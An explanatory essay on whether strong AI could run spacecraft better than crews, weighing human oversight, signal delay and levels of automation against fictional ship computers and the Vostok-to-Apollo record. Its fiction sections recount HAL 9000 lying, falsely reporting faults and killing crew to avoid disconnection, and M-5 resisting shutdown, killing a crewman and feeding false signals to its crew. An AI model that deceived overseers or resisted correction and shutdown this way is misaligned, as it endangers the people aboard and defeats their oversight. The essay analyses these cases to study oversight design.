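# Would strong AI run spacecraft better than their crews, and what would human oversight of such ships still mean?

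## What it takes to run a spacecraft and to oversee one

Three parties run a crewed spacecraft today: the crew, the software aboard, and mission control, the teams on Earth who monitor the ship and direct or advise its crew. The division of work among them has shifted since the first piloted flights in 1961, and both engineers and novelists have asked how much of it software could take over. The most extreme possibility is strong AI, meaning AI that equals or exceeds skilled people across all the tasks of running a ship. A ship AI is the system, real or imagined, that operates a spacecraft from on board. Whether a strong ship AI would do better than a crew depends on what the job involves, and people's ability to oversee it depends a good deal on distance and time.

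### Who does what today

Guidance and navigation means working out where the ship is, where it should go and which engine firings will get it there. People on Earth do much of the planning. Stahl (2025), in *Exploration on autopilot*, writes that every active space mission relies on human control, with teams of experts often stepping in to plan a trajectory. Onboard software then carries out most of the firings, and crews steer by hand now and then. The pilot Victor Glover did so on Artemis II, NASA's ten-day flight around the Moon in April 2026, as David (2026), in *Artemis II pilot thanks NASA for letting him fly Orion by hand*, reported. (Orion is the capsule.)

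Life support covers air, pressure, temperature and water. Automatic controllers do the routine regulation while mission control watches the readings. When something behaves unexpectedly, which engineers call an anomaly, the work becomes fault response. *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions* (Parisi, Panontin and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs a fair example of how that work is divided, a 2013 cooling failure on the International Space Station (ISS). Software acted first, but people on the ground did nearly all of the diagnosis. A pump shut itself down on a low-temperature warning. A flight controller on Earth began restarting it and others worked out which equipment they could safely power down, while the crew carried on with their planned day. Half an hour in, the controllers realised that the cooling loop was still too cold and started troubleshooting a valve. The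 astronauts later helped to switch systems off. After 12 days of round-the-clock work on the ground, the problem was fixed by a spacewalk to replace the pump module.

Scheduling is mostly a ground job too. On the first night of Artemis II, NASA announced that the crew would take a four-hour nap and wake at 7 a.m. to prepare for the next burn. Medical care is also managed mostly from the ground. Under the *Space Flight* rules in the US Code of Federal Regulations, each station expedition has a Crew Surgeon, who has primary responsibility for the health of everyone aboard. When an astronaut performs an ultrasound scan, a doctor on Earth may guide it.

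That leaves command decisions about goals and acceptable risk. NASA knew before Artemis II launched that Orion had a slow helium leak. Associate administrator Amit Kshatriya explained in Starlust's *Will the helium leak in Orion affect Artemis II's re-entry?* that managers accepted the leak because, once Orion was on its way to the Moon, it could have finished the mission without the helium. Engineers could estimate the leak rate, but someone still had to judge that the flight was worth the remaining danger.

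### Automation, autonomy and strong AI

People often use "automation" and "autonomy" interchangeably, but the difference matters for any question about control. In *Autonomous Systems*, a NASA briefing, Fong (2018) describes automation as machinery that follows commands, such as a set of instructions planned in advance, and autonomy as a system's ability to reach its goals without outside direction. An automated system's responses are fixed. The Curiosity rover has some autonomy because, given a destination on Mars, it can use stereo cameras and onboard path planning to find its own way there. Fong also counts people as possible parts of an autonomous system. A crew with good diagnostic software is more independent of mission control, even if the software never acts by itself.

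"Strong AI" describes a system's ability, which is independent of how much its operators let it do. A strong AI that only answers the crew's questions has almost no autonomy, while a rover of modest intelligence may drive alone for hours.

NASA's *Autonomous Systems Taxonomy* (2018) suggests that software could in principle take on most of what controllers and crews do now. The functions it says an autonomous system may need include mission planning, scheduling of power and consumables, motion planning, anomaly detection, fault diagnosis, and fault response, including reconfiguring life support. Medical care is not on the list. The list includes selecting goals "to achieve a mission" but not choosing the mission, and assessing hazards but not deciding how much hazard people should accept.

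### Control, authority and the four powers of oversight

Operational control means running the ship's steering, life support, repairs and schedules from moment to moment. Authority is the right and the practical power to decide what the ship does. The two are separate during every major engine burn. Software ignites the engine and the crew watches the displays, but a flight director on the ground decides whether to burn. "Nothing happens in the room without FLIGHT's 'Go,'" flight director Rick Henfling told a visitor during an Artemis II rehearsal, according to Smithsonian magazine's *It's Almost 'All Systems Go' for Artemis 2*.

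US rules already shift authority toward the people on the scene when something goes wrong. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the ISS Flight Director directs the mission and the station commander works under that direction, but the commander may change the crew's daily routine to deal with contingencies or urgent safety work. On NASA missions elsewhere, the commander answers to the flight director in normal flight but has "absolute authority" to do whatever the safety of the people and the ship requires. The same rules reserve the post for a trained astronaut, so an AI could take over every function of a NASA spacecraft and still hold no legal authority. The commander's practical authority is less secure, because a commander who cannot follow what the software is doing, or cannot act before it does, has little beyond the legal right to command.

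Oversight of a ship AI consists of four powers:

- **To set its aims.** Late in Artemis II, mission managers cancelled a piloting demonstration to make time for a propulsion test, according to Ars Technica's *Orion helium leak no threat to Artemis II reentry* (2026). With a ship AI running the timeline, people would still choose the test over the demonstration, and the AI would rebuild the schedule around their choice.
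- **To approve or refuse its actions.** The AI computes a burn toward the Moon and then waits for the flight director's "go".
- **To take over control.** A pilot sees the ship drifting off line during a docking and takes the hand controller. This is an override, and human rating, the certification that a spacecraft is fit to carry people, depends partly on it.
- **To correct, shut down or replace it.** The AI keeps trusting a broken pressure sensor, so the crew stops it, loads a corrected version and restarts it. Vera (2025), in *From Space to Street*, lists "autonomy inhibition", the ability to hold back automatic functions, among the capabilities that a Mars crew needs. With a strong AI this power also rests on corrigibility, the AI's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down.

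People can hold these powers in different degrees. The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles. Its ten levels, in paraphrase:

| Level | The computer's part | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out a finished decision | Does all the deciding |
| 2 | Works out the options | Chooses |
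| 3 | Works out the options and suggests one | Chooses, with or without the suggestion |
| 4 | Selects an action | Does it or doesn't |
| 5 | Selects an action and performs it after approval | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Selects an action, announces it, and performs it unless stopped | Has time to veto |
| 7 | Does the whole job and always reports it | Learns of it afterwards |
| 8 | Does the whole job and reports it on request | Has to ask |
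| 9 | Does the whole job and selects what to report | May never hear of it |
| 10 | Determines whether to do the job at all, and whether to report it | None |

Different jobs on a ship run at different levels of automation. The cooling pump that shut itself down in 2013 was working at about level 7, while the burn toward the Moon is nearer level 5. In 2000 Sheridan and two colleagues refined the scheme by splitting each job into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, with a separate level for each. This version suits a ship AI better, because its operators might leave the analysis of a fault entirely to the AI but still require human approval before it closes a hatch.

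People keep the full power to approve up to level 5, have only a veto at level 6, and have neither from level 7 on. The scale barely covers the other powers. A system at level 10 could still have an off switch, and people may have chosen its aims years earlier.

### Signal delay and the time to act

Radio travels at the speed of light, so distance sets a minimum on how long a message takes. A one-way signal takes 1.2 seconds to reach the Moon and between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, according to ASU News' *Autonomous spacecraft?*. Reaching Proxima Centauri, the nearest star after the Sun, takes about 4.2 years. Parisi and colleagues give a round trip of 3 seconds for Apollo but expect 5 to 14 seconds for Artemis missions to the lunar surface, because ground equipment in NASA's Deep Space Network now adds delays.

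A crew at Mars would mostly face delays near the upper end of the Earth-Mars range. In *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions*, McBrayer, Chai and Judd modelled four missions leaving Earth in 2039 and found one-way delays of 15 to 21 minutes while the crew is at Mars. The Sun would also disrupt the link for roughly two to three weeks during each mission. A relay spacecraft off to one side could restore contact, but it would add about five minutes each way.

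Whether people on Earth can step in during an anomaly depends on how this delay compares with the time to effect, the time between a fault and the harm it causes if nobody acts. Somebody or something has to detect the fault. The data then travels to Earth, controllers diagnose the problem and decide what to do, and their command travels back. Oversight from Earth is possible only if

$$t_{\text{detect}} + 2d + t_{\text{diagnose}} + t_{\text{decide}} < T$$

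where $d$ is the signal delay and $T$ the time to effect.

Suppose a ship is 20 minutes from Earth by radio, and a cabin leak will make the pressure dangerous in 30 minutes. Even if sensors catch the leak at once, the data reaches Earth at minute 20, and a command sent immediately arrives at minute 40, ten minutes too late. Better controllers would not help, because the signals alone take 40 minutes. Realistically, the reply would take longer, since slides by Parisi and colleagues assume about 15 minutes to work a problem, which would delay the command until minute 55.

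The same leak near the Moon would leave more than 29 minutes for diagnosis and decision. If controllers on Earth need 15 minutes to do that work, they can respond in time only up to a one-way delay of 7.5 minutes, or about 135 million kilometres. A ship bound for Mars would pass that distance on the way. The limit is closer to Earth for faster faults, so controllers would lose oversight of the ship gradually, starting with the fastest faults.

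An alarm on Artemis II shows how little time there can be to respond, even near Earth. Dobrijevic (2026), in *'Cabin leak suspected'*, reports Glover's recollection that a warning of a suspected leak came 15 minutes before a crucial engine burn, and that a warning five minutes later could have changed everything. Controllers found the pressure stable, and flight director Judd Frieling later called the alarm a "false indication", according to JOE.ie. The ship was still in Earth orbit, where signal delay hardly matters. With a one-way delay of 20 minutes, the warning would have reached Earth five minutes after the planned ignition.

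Meeting this condition makes oversight from Earth possible but doesn't ensure that it works well, because the condition allows for only one exchange and leaves out the time to carry out the remedy. During the Apollo 13 emergency, as Parisi and colleagues recount, controllers believed that one fuel cell had 18 minutes of power left, while the procedure for moving navigation data to the lunar module normally took about 20. They shortened the procedure by voice as they went, and the crew checked one four-line instruction with them three times. With a 40-minute round trip, those three checks would take two hours. A crew on the way to Mars would send its questions together, but that works badly when each answer determines the next question. NASA (2022) cites a trial in which crews with delays of 300 seconds or more performed about as well as crews with no contact.

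Delay weakens some of the four powers more than others. A level 6 veto needs a waiting period longer than two signal trips plus the controllers' thinking time, so more than 44 minutes when Mars is farthest away. That works for a course correction planned for next week, but not for a leak. People can set aims without needing a quick reply, and can give some approvals in advance. The ISS already works partly this way, with Flight Rules that record decisions made before the mission to reduce discussion during it. These rules cover only the situations their writers foresaw. At Proxima Centauri, where a question and its answer would take about eight and a half years, Earth's oversight would consist almost entirely of such rules.

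For people aboard, $2d$ is practically zero, so their own speed becomes the limit. If a ship AI diagnoses a fault in two seconds and harm follows in twenty, a crew member who needs a minute to understand the AI's proposed response cannot usefully approve it.

Parisi and colleagues assume in their slides that the ground will always have more expertise and more people, so any problem slow enough to discuss with Earth goes to Earth. A strong AI aboard would end the ground's advantage in expertise. People might still want Earth to make those decisions, but their reason would then be its authority rather than its knowledge.

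### What "better than a crew" could mean

The death rate alone is a poor measure of how well an AI runs a ship. An AI could score perfectly on it by turning back at every alarm, including the false one on Artemis II. NASA does not promise its crews safety. *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?*, from The Planetary Society, describes how the agency weighs the dangers of a flight and decides how much to do about each. Comparing death rates on deep-space voyages would also take generations, because crewed flights beyond low Earth orbit are so rare that Artemis II was the first in 53 years. Most of the evidence will therefore have to come from simulators.

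A second measure is how much of the mission gets done. Stahl cites a test at a Mars-like site in which a rover that planned its own work finished a science campaign 80% faster than one operated by traditional methods. But people choose what counts as achievement, and an AI that collects more samples by cutting safety margins scores better on this measure but worse on deaths.

Speed of response is the easiest ability to test, and probably the one in which software can most easily outperform a crew. It matters when a fault will soon cause harm. If there are thirty minutes to spare, it is better to close the right valve in five minutes than the wrong one in half a second.

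The hardest measure would be the range of unforeseen faults the ship AI can solve, and I think it would also be the most informative one for a long voyage.

Vera notes that response procedures are "one failure deep", meaning that they cover a single fault but not a second one on top of it. Software with fixed responses has the same weakness. According to Parisi and colleagues, handling such faults takes creativity and an understanding of how the ship's systems affect one another, and today that comes mostly from people on the ground. This reliance on the ground also affects which crew a ship AI should be tested against. An astronaut in Earth orbit can talk to dozens of specialists right away, while an astronaut near Mars can reach the same specialists only with a 40-minute delay. An AI might lose to the first team and beat the second on the same fault, so a fair trial would have to specify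 both the signal delay and the fault, and use faults that neither side has practised.

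## Ship computers in fiction, 1945–1968

Writers put computers in charge of crewed ships well before engineers could. Isaac Asimov's short story "Escape!" appeared in August 1945, sixteen years before the first piloted spaceflight, and by 1968 two ship computers had killed people in film and television. The writers chose the outcomes, so these stories aren't evidence of how real machines behave. But each writer had to decide what the machine controls, whether anyone can switch it off, and what happens to the crew afterwards.

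### Asimov and Herbert

In Asimov's "Escape!", a computer belonging to a rival of the company U.S. Robots has wrecked itself while trying to design an engine for jumping through hyperspace. U.S. Robots wants to give the same problem to its own computer, the Brain, which obeys Asimov's First Law of Robotics: a robot may not harm a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. Its robot psychologist, Susan Calvin, suspects that the solution involves somebody's death, so she tells the Brain in advance not to worry much about that.

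The Brain survives the problem and directs the building of a ship. Two of the company's troubleshooters, Powell and Donovan, go aboard, and the ship takes off before they realise it. It has no beds or showers, and no food except canned beans and milk. It also has no manual controls, so the two men can only wait. After two jumps the ship brings them home safely. Calvin works out that the crew briefly stops existing during a jump, which counts as death under the First Law. Her instruction had weakened the law just enough for the Brain to finish its work, and it dealt with the remaining conflict by playing practical jokes, such as supplying only beans and milk.

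People in the story use only the first of the four powers of oversight, setting the machine's aims, and they use it before the ship exists. Calvin relaxes the most important safety rule without knowing what the Brain will do with the extra freedom. The Brain solves a problem that destroyed its competitor and returns both passengers alive, but nobody approved the flight, and the passengers could not have stopped it.

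Frank Herbert's *Destination: Void* first ran in *Galaxy* magazine in August 1965 as "Do I Wake or Dream?". In the novel, the starship *Earthling* carries a small waking crew and many colonists in hibernation. A disembodied human brain, the "Organic Mental Core", is supposed to run the ship because the work is too complex and constant for people. At the start of the story, that brain and its two replacements fail. The crew can still fly by hand, taking turns at a control board that requires unbroken attention, but they cannot keep it up for the whole voyage, so they set out to build a conscious machine from the ship's computer.

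The planners on the Moon had intended this. An earlier attempt to create machine consciousness on Earth had ended in disaster, so they moved the experiment to a distant ship, where it would endanger the crew rather than Earth, and counted on an emergency to make the crew succeed. As a further safeguard, they ordered the ship's chaplain-psychiatrist, Raja Flattery, to destroy the ship if the new mind proved dangerous.

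The crew succeeds, and the new mind, later called Ship, gains power over space and time, carries everyone to a planet in an instant and requires them to decide how they will worship it. Flattery's orders might have been useful while the crew was still building the machine, but they are of very little use against a mind this powerful. Ship is closer to the Minds of Iain M. Banks's later Culture novels than to any computer a crew might hope to supervise.

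### HAL 9000

Stanley Kubrick and Arthur C. Clarke wrote the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* and Clarke's novel of the same name at the same time, and both came out in 1968. The film, the novel and the drafts all differ. An early screenplay, Kubrick and Clarke's *2001* (posted online in 2024), is especially useful here because it spells out technical steps that the film does not explain. The ship, *Discovery*, is bound for Saturn in the draft and the novel, but for Jupiter in the film.

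Walsh's *I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that* describes how HAL 9000 oversees all of *Discovery*'s operations and keeps the crew company. Astronauts Dave Bowman and Frank Poole are awake, and three more are in hibernation. In the draft, Bowman and Poole inspect the ship, do experiments and household chores, report to mission control, and go outside in small pods to make repairs. They can also take over some functions by hand, but they have to ask HAL. When Bowman wants to aim the antenna himself, he says "Give me the manual antenna alignment, please," and HAL gives him control. The override therefore works only as long as HAL cooperates, and nobody aboard seems to find this odd.

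The trouble starts when HAL predicts that a part used to point the ship's communications antenna at Earth will fail within 72 hours. One of the astronauts goes out and replaces it. The old part then passes every test, in the draft even at a hundred per cent overload, and Poole at first thinks the test equipment isn't sensitive enough. Soon HAL reports that the replacement is about to fail too, but that part also tests perfectly. When Bowman raises this, HAL answers that it is incapable of being wrong.

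In the draft, mission control suggests leaving the next suspect part in place to see whether it fails. In the finished film, HAL makes that proposal instead. The film also adds a check by an identical computer on Earth, which concludes that HAL has made a mistake. HAL blames human error. In the novel, according to LitCharts' *2001*, the chief programmer, Dr Simonson, reports from Earth that the fault lies in HAL's prediction circuits.

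The astronauts next plan to disconnect HAL, and the draft describes the plan in more detail. Bowman radios that they want to take the computer off all ship operations and continue under the control of computers on Earth. He admits that the radio delay adds risk but prefers that risk to an unreliable machine. A message takes half an hour each way, so the crew would have to handle any fault that did harm within an hour. The trade is reasonable if the radio works. Mission control is just agreeing to study the idea when the picture fades and HAL announces that the antenna part has failed after all.

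In the film, Bowman and Poole shut themselves in a pod so that HAL cannot hear them, but HAL reads their lips through the window. It uses a pod to kill Poole while he is outside the ship. When Bowman goes after the body in another pod, HAL turns off the life support of the three sleeping crew members and refuses to let Bowman back in. In *hal dialog*, the University of Illinois' transcript of that exchange, HAL says that the mission is too important for Bowman to jeopardise and that it cannot allow the men to disconnect it.

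The draft and the novel have a different second act, which is more instructive about oversight. After Poole's death, Bowman decides to wake the others and asks for manual control of the hibernation system. HAL offers to do it for him and tells him that he is upset and should take a stress pill. When Bowman, as commander, orders HAL to give him manual control, HAL cites a subroutine under which the computer must take control if the crew is dead or incapacitated. Engineers could defend such a rule, since an unconscious crew can't fly the ship. The flaw is that HAL also judges whether the crew is incapacitated, and it counts Bowman as incapacitated when he is grieving and disagrees with it.

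Bowman then threatens to disconnect HAL. HAL warns that without contact with Earth the ship will become "a helpless derelict", but releases the control when Bowman insists. Moments later HAL opens the doors and lets out the air. Bowman has seconds to reach an emergency shelter, and the sleepers die. In the novel he remembers a designer's remark that fail-safe systems protect against accident and stupidity but not against "deliberate malice", as LitCharts recounts. The ship's doors presumably had interlocks to stop a careless astronaut from opening them all at once, but those interlocks relied on HAL.

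Every version ends with Bowman in the room that holds HAL's memory. In the film he gets back into the ship without a helmet, through an emergency airlock that HAL evidently cannot lock. He removes the memory modules one by one while HAL pleads with him. As its mind fades, HAL recites its first demonstration and sings a song. In the draft he pulls transparent blocks from a store of hundreds, then turns the lights back on at a panel marked "EMERGENCY POWER AND LIFE SUPPORT". He closes the doors from a second board, for emergency manual controls. He then goes outside, fits the new antenna parts himself and calls home.

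### A rebel or a machine with conflicting orders

People often credit the explanation of HAL's behaviour to Clarke's sequel, *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982). In that book, HAL's maker, Dr Chandra, restarts the computer and traces the killings to an order to hide the mission's real purpose, investigating an alien object, from Bowman and Poole. The order conflicted with HAL's basic design, which was to report information accurately and without concealment. In the 1984 film of the sequel, Chandra says more bitterly that HAL "was told to lie by people who find it easy to lie", a line quoted in USC's critical essay *2001*.

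Clarke already had the idea much earlier, in his 1968 novel. *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (Dennett, 2020) quotes the novel's description of a "conflict between truth, and concealment of truth" that was slowly destroying HAL's integrity. The early screenplay also includes this conflict and shows HAL lying. Poole, who has heard a rumour about a hidden purpose, gives HAL a series of true-or-false statements. The last is that the mission has no aim beyond exploration and general knowledge, and HAL replies that this is true. After the disaster, Simonson plays the recording back to Bowman and says of HAL, "We have ordered him to disobey his conscience," though he calls his theory very speculative. Another draft included a second HAL to explain what was wrong with the first, according to Archives Hub's *Stanley Kubrick*. Kubrick cut nearly all of this from the finished film, which is why viewers who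 know only the film tend to see a rebellion.

On that reading, HAL puts the mission and its own survival above its orders, and its talk of enthusiasm and confidence is a cover. Oversight would then mean giving the crew test equipment that the machine cannot influence, a place to talk where it cannot see them, and a way to shut it down that does not go through its own software. *Discovery* had a decent way to shut HAL down but a poor place to talk unseen.

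If the orders caused the trouble, someone should have compared the instruction to conceal with the instruction to be truthful before launch, and decided which one took priority. HAL also needed a person to whom it could report the conflict. Nobody aboard could fill that role because, as SparkNotes points out, the only others on the ship who knew the secret were the three sleeping astronauts. The people on Earth knew it too, but they had written the orders. Bowman was commander only in name, since others had set the ship's aims without telling him. Telling him and Poole the truth would have removed the conflict, and giving up the secret would have been a much smaller loss than losing the computer.

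Chandra tries this remedy near the end of the sequel film. He has to tell HAL that *Discovery* will probably be destroyed if HAL carries out the next engine burn. HAL goes ahead after learning the real reason for the burn.

Neither reading covers all the facts by itself. A reviewer for Mind Matters (2026) was puzzled that a loop in a program should end in killing, and fairly so, since contradictory orders explain HAL's false fault reports but not the murders. Clarke's novel gives HAL a motive: it had never been unconscious and took disconnection to mean death. According to SparkNotes, all would have been well in the novel if nobody had threatened to disconnect it. The crew's attempt to correct the malfunction therefore led to the killings, because HAL had a strong reason to stay switched on and controlled the doors. Researchers later formalized the problem of machines that have reason to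 resist being switched off.

The philosopher Dennett approaches the same question through criminal law, under which murder requires a guilty mind. He argues that HAL has the beliefs and desires about its own beliefs and desires needed for moral responsibility, but also shows signs of qualifying for an excuse such as insanity. If HAL is excused, some of the blame passes to whoever ordered the lie.

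In Clarke's *2010*, the crew that revives HAL corrects its orders but also keeps a way to switch it off. They report that HAL's rehabilitation is going well, that it is in effect on probation, and that they have taken steps to give themselves complete control "as a last resort".

### M-5

The *Star Trek* episode "The Ultimate Computer" was first broadcast on 8 March 1968, a few weeks before *2001* opened. It gives its computer a fairer trial than HAL gets. Starfleet installs a new computer, the M-5, on the starship *Enterprise* to see whether it can run the ship with a crew of twenty. Captain Kirk's role during the test is to watch. The M-5's inventor, Richard Daystrom, wants to spare people from dying in space.

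For a while M-5 is plainly better than the crew. *The Ultimate Computer*, Keith DeCandido's review in Reactor, recounts a surprise battle drill in which M-5 answers the hail and sounds the alert before the officers can, and reacts faster than any human could. The helmsman and navigator just read out what it is doing. DeCandido notes that only Uhura, the communications officer, still has work. M-5 also picks a landing party. It chooses a junior geologist over the one Kirk would take, because the junior geologist once served on a merchant ship in the area, and it leaves out Kirk and the ship's doctor, McCoy, as non-essential personnel.

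Kirk is unhappy about M-5. He tells McCoy that only a fool would stand in the way of progress, but he also wonders whether he objects to the computer because it is dangerous or because it is taking his job. McCoy answers, in TrekCore's *Episode Quotes*, that people pity anyone else whom a machine puts out of work but feel otherwise once their own post is at stake. After the drill, the opposing commander sends his compliments to M-5 and his regards to "Captain Dunsel", using cadets' slang for a part that serves no useful purpose. Kirk leaves the bridge. Laurence Wolfe's original script was mainly about the computer and its inventor. D.C. Fontana rewrote it to focus on the fear of being replaced, at a time when Americans were losing jobs to mechanisation. That fear could also weaken oversight, because a captain who suspects his own motives may wait too long to intervene, and his superiors have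 a ready excuse for ignoring him when he does.

There had been small signs. M-5 had cut power and life support to several decks, which Daystrom explained by saying that they were empty, and it kept drawing more energy. Then it goes out of its way to destroy an unmanned ore freighter that poses no threat. An episode guide, *The Ultimate Computer*, follows the attempts to stop it:

1. Kirk orders the bridge controls to disengage M-5. They have no effect, and neither does manual override from engineering.
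2. He goes to the machine itself to switch it off, and a force field throws him back.
3. A crewman, Harper, tries to cut its power supply. M-5 connects itself directly to the engines with an energy beam, which kills him.
4. The first officer, Spock, and the engineer, Scott, try to bypass it at a relay. M-5 has already rerouted its commands and left the relay live as a decoy.

The fourth attempt is the most worrying because the crew briefly believes it has worked. According to Memory Alpha, a *Star Trek* encyclopedia, M-5 kept sending false signals through the old lines. Until then the crew could at least see that they had lost control, but now they cannot trust their instruments.

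M-5 next treats a scheduled war game as a real attack, killing everyone aboard the starship *Excalibur*, and the fleet gets permission to destroy the *Enterprise*. Daystrom admits that he copied patterns from his own mind onto the circuits. He tries to reason with the machine but breaks down, and Kirk takes over. M-5 tells Kirk that it must survive in order to protect people. Kirk asks about murder, which M-5 says is contrary to the laws of man and God. He tells it to scan the *Excalibur*, where it finds nobody alive, and then asks it the penalty for murder. M-5 concludes that it must die, lowers the ship's shields and shuts down.

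Kirk's argument succeeds because Daystrom copied his own mind into M-5. TrekToday's *The Ultimate Computer* observes that Kirk appeals to Daystrom's ethical beliefs, so the copy that made M-5 unstable also gave it a conscience. Persuasion leaves the decision with the machine, so it is not one of the four powers of oversight. It would have failed against a computer that didn't care about murder or could rebut the argument. Kirk could also make his case only after M-5 had killed a crew, because those deaths were his evidence.

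### Pulling the plug

A physical shutdown fully works only in *2001*. Powell and Donovan have no switch, and would be worse off with one, because only the machine can bring them back through hyperspace. Spock and Scott do unplug M-5, but only after it has stopped resisting. In *Destination: Void* the controllers fail before anyone has to switch them off. For the rest of the novel, the exhausted crew can fly the ship only for a while, and then have to build something more powerful than the controllers they lost.

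The *Enterprise* suffers least from the shutdown itself, because it was built for a human crew and its officers know how to fly it. Even so, it spends some minutes without shields or working communications in front of a fleet that has orders to destroy it. Kirk keeps the shields down, betting correctly that the other commander will not fire on a defenceless ship.

Bowman loses more by switching off his ship's computer. The emergency boards keep him alive, and they are probably the best safety engineering in any of the four stories, since they work without HAL. But they only cover power, air and doors. The draft's mission plan had the whole crew hibernating for about five years until a recovery ship arrived, and it leaves open who would watch over a lone sleeper with the computer gone. HAL's warning about a derelict was self-serving but partly true. The more of the ship a computer runs, the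 more a crew loses by switching it off, and a computer trying to stay on can point this out.

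## Pilots and automatic control, 1961–1997

### Vostok and Mercury

Yuri Gagarin made the first piloted spaceflight on 12 April 1961, in a ship he could not steer without a code. Soviet engineers had designed Vostok to fly itself from launch to landing, and some doctors feared that weightlessness would make a cosmonaut mentally unstable. So the engineers locked the manual controls behind a three-digit code, 125, and left the code in a sealed envelope in the cabin. A cosmonaut who could open the envelope and enter the code was presumably sane enough to fly. Colleagues told Gagarin the code before launch, and he never had to use it.

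Vostok's lock tested whether the person aboard was fit to take over, the same judgement HAL makes about Bowman in the early *2001* screenplay. The lock was much safer for the pilot, because any clear-headed person could pass the test and nothing aboard could change the answer. Later Soviet crews did need their manual controls. In March 1965 the automatic system failed to line up Voskhod 2 for its return, so the commander, Pavel Belyayev, turned the ship by hand and fired the engine. He and Alexei Leonov survived, landing in a forest hundreds of kilometres off course.

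NASA's first crewed capsule, Mercury, could also fly by itself, and chimpanzees made two of its test flights in 1961. In *Book Review*, which covers David Mindell's history *Digital Apollo*, Spitzmiller recalls a heated dispute over whether the man in the capsule should be a passive passenger or an active pilot. Other pilots teased the astronauts, who were military test pilots themselves, about being "spam in a can". The astronauts pressed for a proper window and a larger part in the flying, and largely got them. Gordon Cooper needed both in May 1963, when electrical faults disabled his automatic control system late in a 34-hour flight. He lined up the capsule by eye, fired the retrorockets himself and came down a few miles from the recovery ship.

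Two rescues are weak evidence of how often a pilot helps, because flights on which the automatic system works and the pilot does nothing attract less attention. The pilots' control was also limited, since they could turn the capsule and start its return but couldn't choose a new destination. The two programmes differed mainly in whether they assumed that a pilot was fit to use the controls. A cosmonaut had to show that he was, while an astronaut had the controls from launch.

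### How Apollo landed

The Apollo lunar module, which carried two astronauts down to the Moon, depended on its computer for nearly the whole descent. The computer held about 72 kilobytes of fixed programs and had 4 kilobytes of working memory. *Apollo Lunar Landing GN&C Lessons Learned*, by Ragsdale, who worked on the lunar module simulator, and *Human Lunar Landing Experience On Project Apollo*, by Eppler (2019), describe the stages of the descent in detail.

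The braking program, P63, began firing the engine about 15 km up, with the craft moving at 1.7 km/s. Shortly before ignition the display flashed, and an astronaut had to press the "proceed" key to start the burn. The computer then ran the engine and thrusters, recalculating the craft's position and speed every two seconds. The astronauts flew most of this stage feet first and facing upwards, so they could not see the ground. They compared the computer's numbers with a printed card and stood ready to abort. The computer did not use the landing radar's readings until the crew and mission control had compared the radar's altitude with the computer's estimate and an astronaut had keyed in an acceptance.

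At about 2.2 km the approach program, P64, tipped the craft towards upright, and the commander saw the landing site for the first time. The computer displayed an angle, his crewmate read it aloud, and the commander looked past the matching mark on a scale etched into his window to see where the computer was taking them. If he disliked the spot, he nudged the hand controller. Each nudge moved the target half a degree forwards or back, or two degrees to the side, and the computer steered for the new spot.

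For the final stretch the designers provided three programs:

- **P65 (automatic).** The computer cancelled all horizontal movement and brought the craft straight down at 0.9 m/s until it touched the surface.
- **P66 (shared).** The commander set the craft's attitude, meaning the way it tilted, and its sink rate. Tilting the craft also tilted the engine, which pushed it sideways. Each click of a switch changed the sink rate by 0.3 m/s. The computer ran the throttle to hold that rate, and kept the tilt steady when the commander let go of the stick.
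- **P67 (manual).** The commander worked both the tilt and the throttle.

According to Ragsdale, NASA dropped P67 before Apollo 11 because simulations showed that it gave the pilot too much to do. Simple physics helps explain why. When the craft tilts by an angle $\theta$, only a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the engine's thrust holds it up, so every sideways correction makes it sink faster unless the engine throttles up. The craft also gets lighter as it burns fuel, so it needs less thrust. In P66 the computer handled both effects, so the commander could look out of the window.

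All six Apollo Moon landings used the computer program P66, usually from about 150 m up. P66 split a single job between pilot and computer, much as Sheridan and his colleagues later proposed. The pilot chose where to go and how fast, and the computer calculated and applied the thrust.

The crew also had a second, simpler computer, the Abort Guidance System. A different contractor had developed it separately, so that the two computers were unlikely to share a mistake. It wasn't accurate enough for a planned landing, but it could take the craft back to orbit, and the astronauts used it throughout the descent to check the main computer. Bowman and Poole had no separately developed backup computer aboard *Discovery*.

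### Were the pilots needed?

The best case for the pilot is Apollo 11's landing on 20 July 1969. The craft came round from behind the Moon about 6 m/s too fast, partly because earlier thruster firings had altered its speed while the navigation program wasn't running, so it was going to land five or six kilometres beyond its target. Stray data from a second radar then overloaded the computer and set off alarms. Mission control decided within 16 seconds that the first alarm was harmless, but the alarms kept both astronauts looking at their instruments. Neil Armstrong said afterwards that they could not really look at the landing area until they were below 2,000 feet (about 600 m).

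Armstrong then saw that the computer was steering the lander toward a field of boulders beside West Crater, which is about 190 m wide. At an altitude of roughly 200 m he took over attitude control, and soon afterwards switched to P66. He flew past the crater and landed with 40 to 50 seconds of fuel left.

Armstrong did this without asking anyone. ScienceBlog's *Why Neil Armstrong flew the final approach to Tranquility Base* notes that only he saw the hazard, and that he was too busy flying to discuss it with mission control. Eppler adds that the flight controllers had no idea what was happening but let him continue. The signal delay was short, but getting an abort decision from the ground could take as long as 20 seconds because people had to notice a problem and discuss it. Mission control had rules for calling off a landing but little practical power to enforce them near the surface. Gene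 Cernan, who commanded Apollo 17, recalled a rule against landing after a failure of the main guidance system, and wondered whether a crew a few hundred feet up would have obeyed it.

Ragsdale thinks that Apollo 11 would probably have crashed in P65, the automatic landing program. That seems right, given the boulders, which the computer could not detect. Its radar measured height and speed, and its model of the Moon was a smooth sphere. Planners could not have given it a better map, since even for Apollo 16, three years later, the best photographs of the site showed nothing smaller than about 20 m.

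The record does not clearly support Eppler's stronger claim that pilots were essential on every flight because all six commanders judged the computer's landing spot unsatisfactory. On Apollo 12, the commander had chosen the middle of a crater as the aim point because he never expected the guidance to be so accurate, and he then had to steer away from it. David Scott moved the target 18 times on Apollo 15, more than anyone else, but some of those changes were made to undo a human mistake. Mission control told him that he was about 3,000 feet too far south after the error had already gone from the trajectory, so he steered north, recognised some landmarks and steered back. On Apollo 16, the system worked so well that John Young was tempted to let it land by itself. He changed his mind when he saw that it was heading for a shallow crater about 15 m across, which may or may not have been dangerous.

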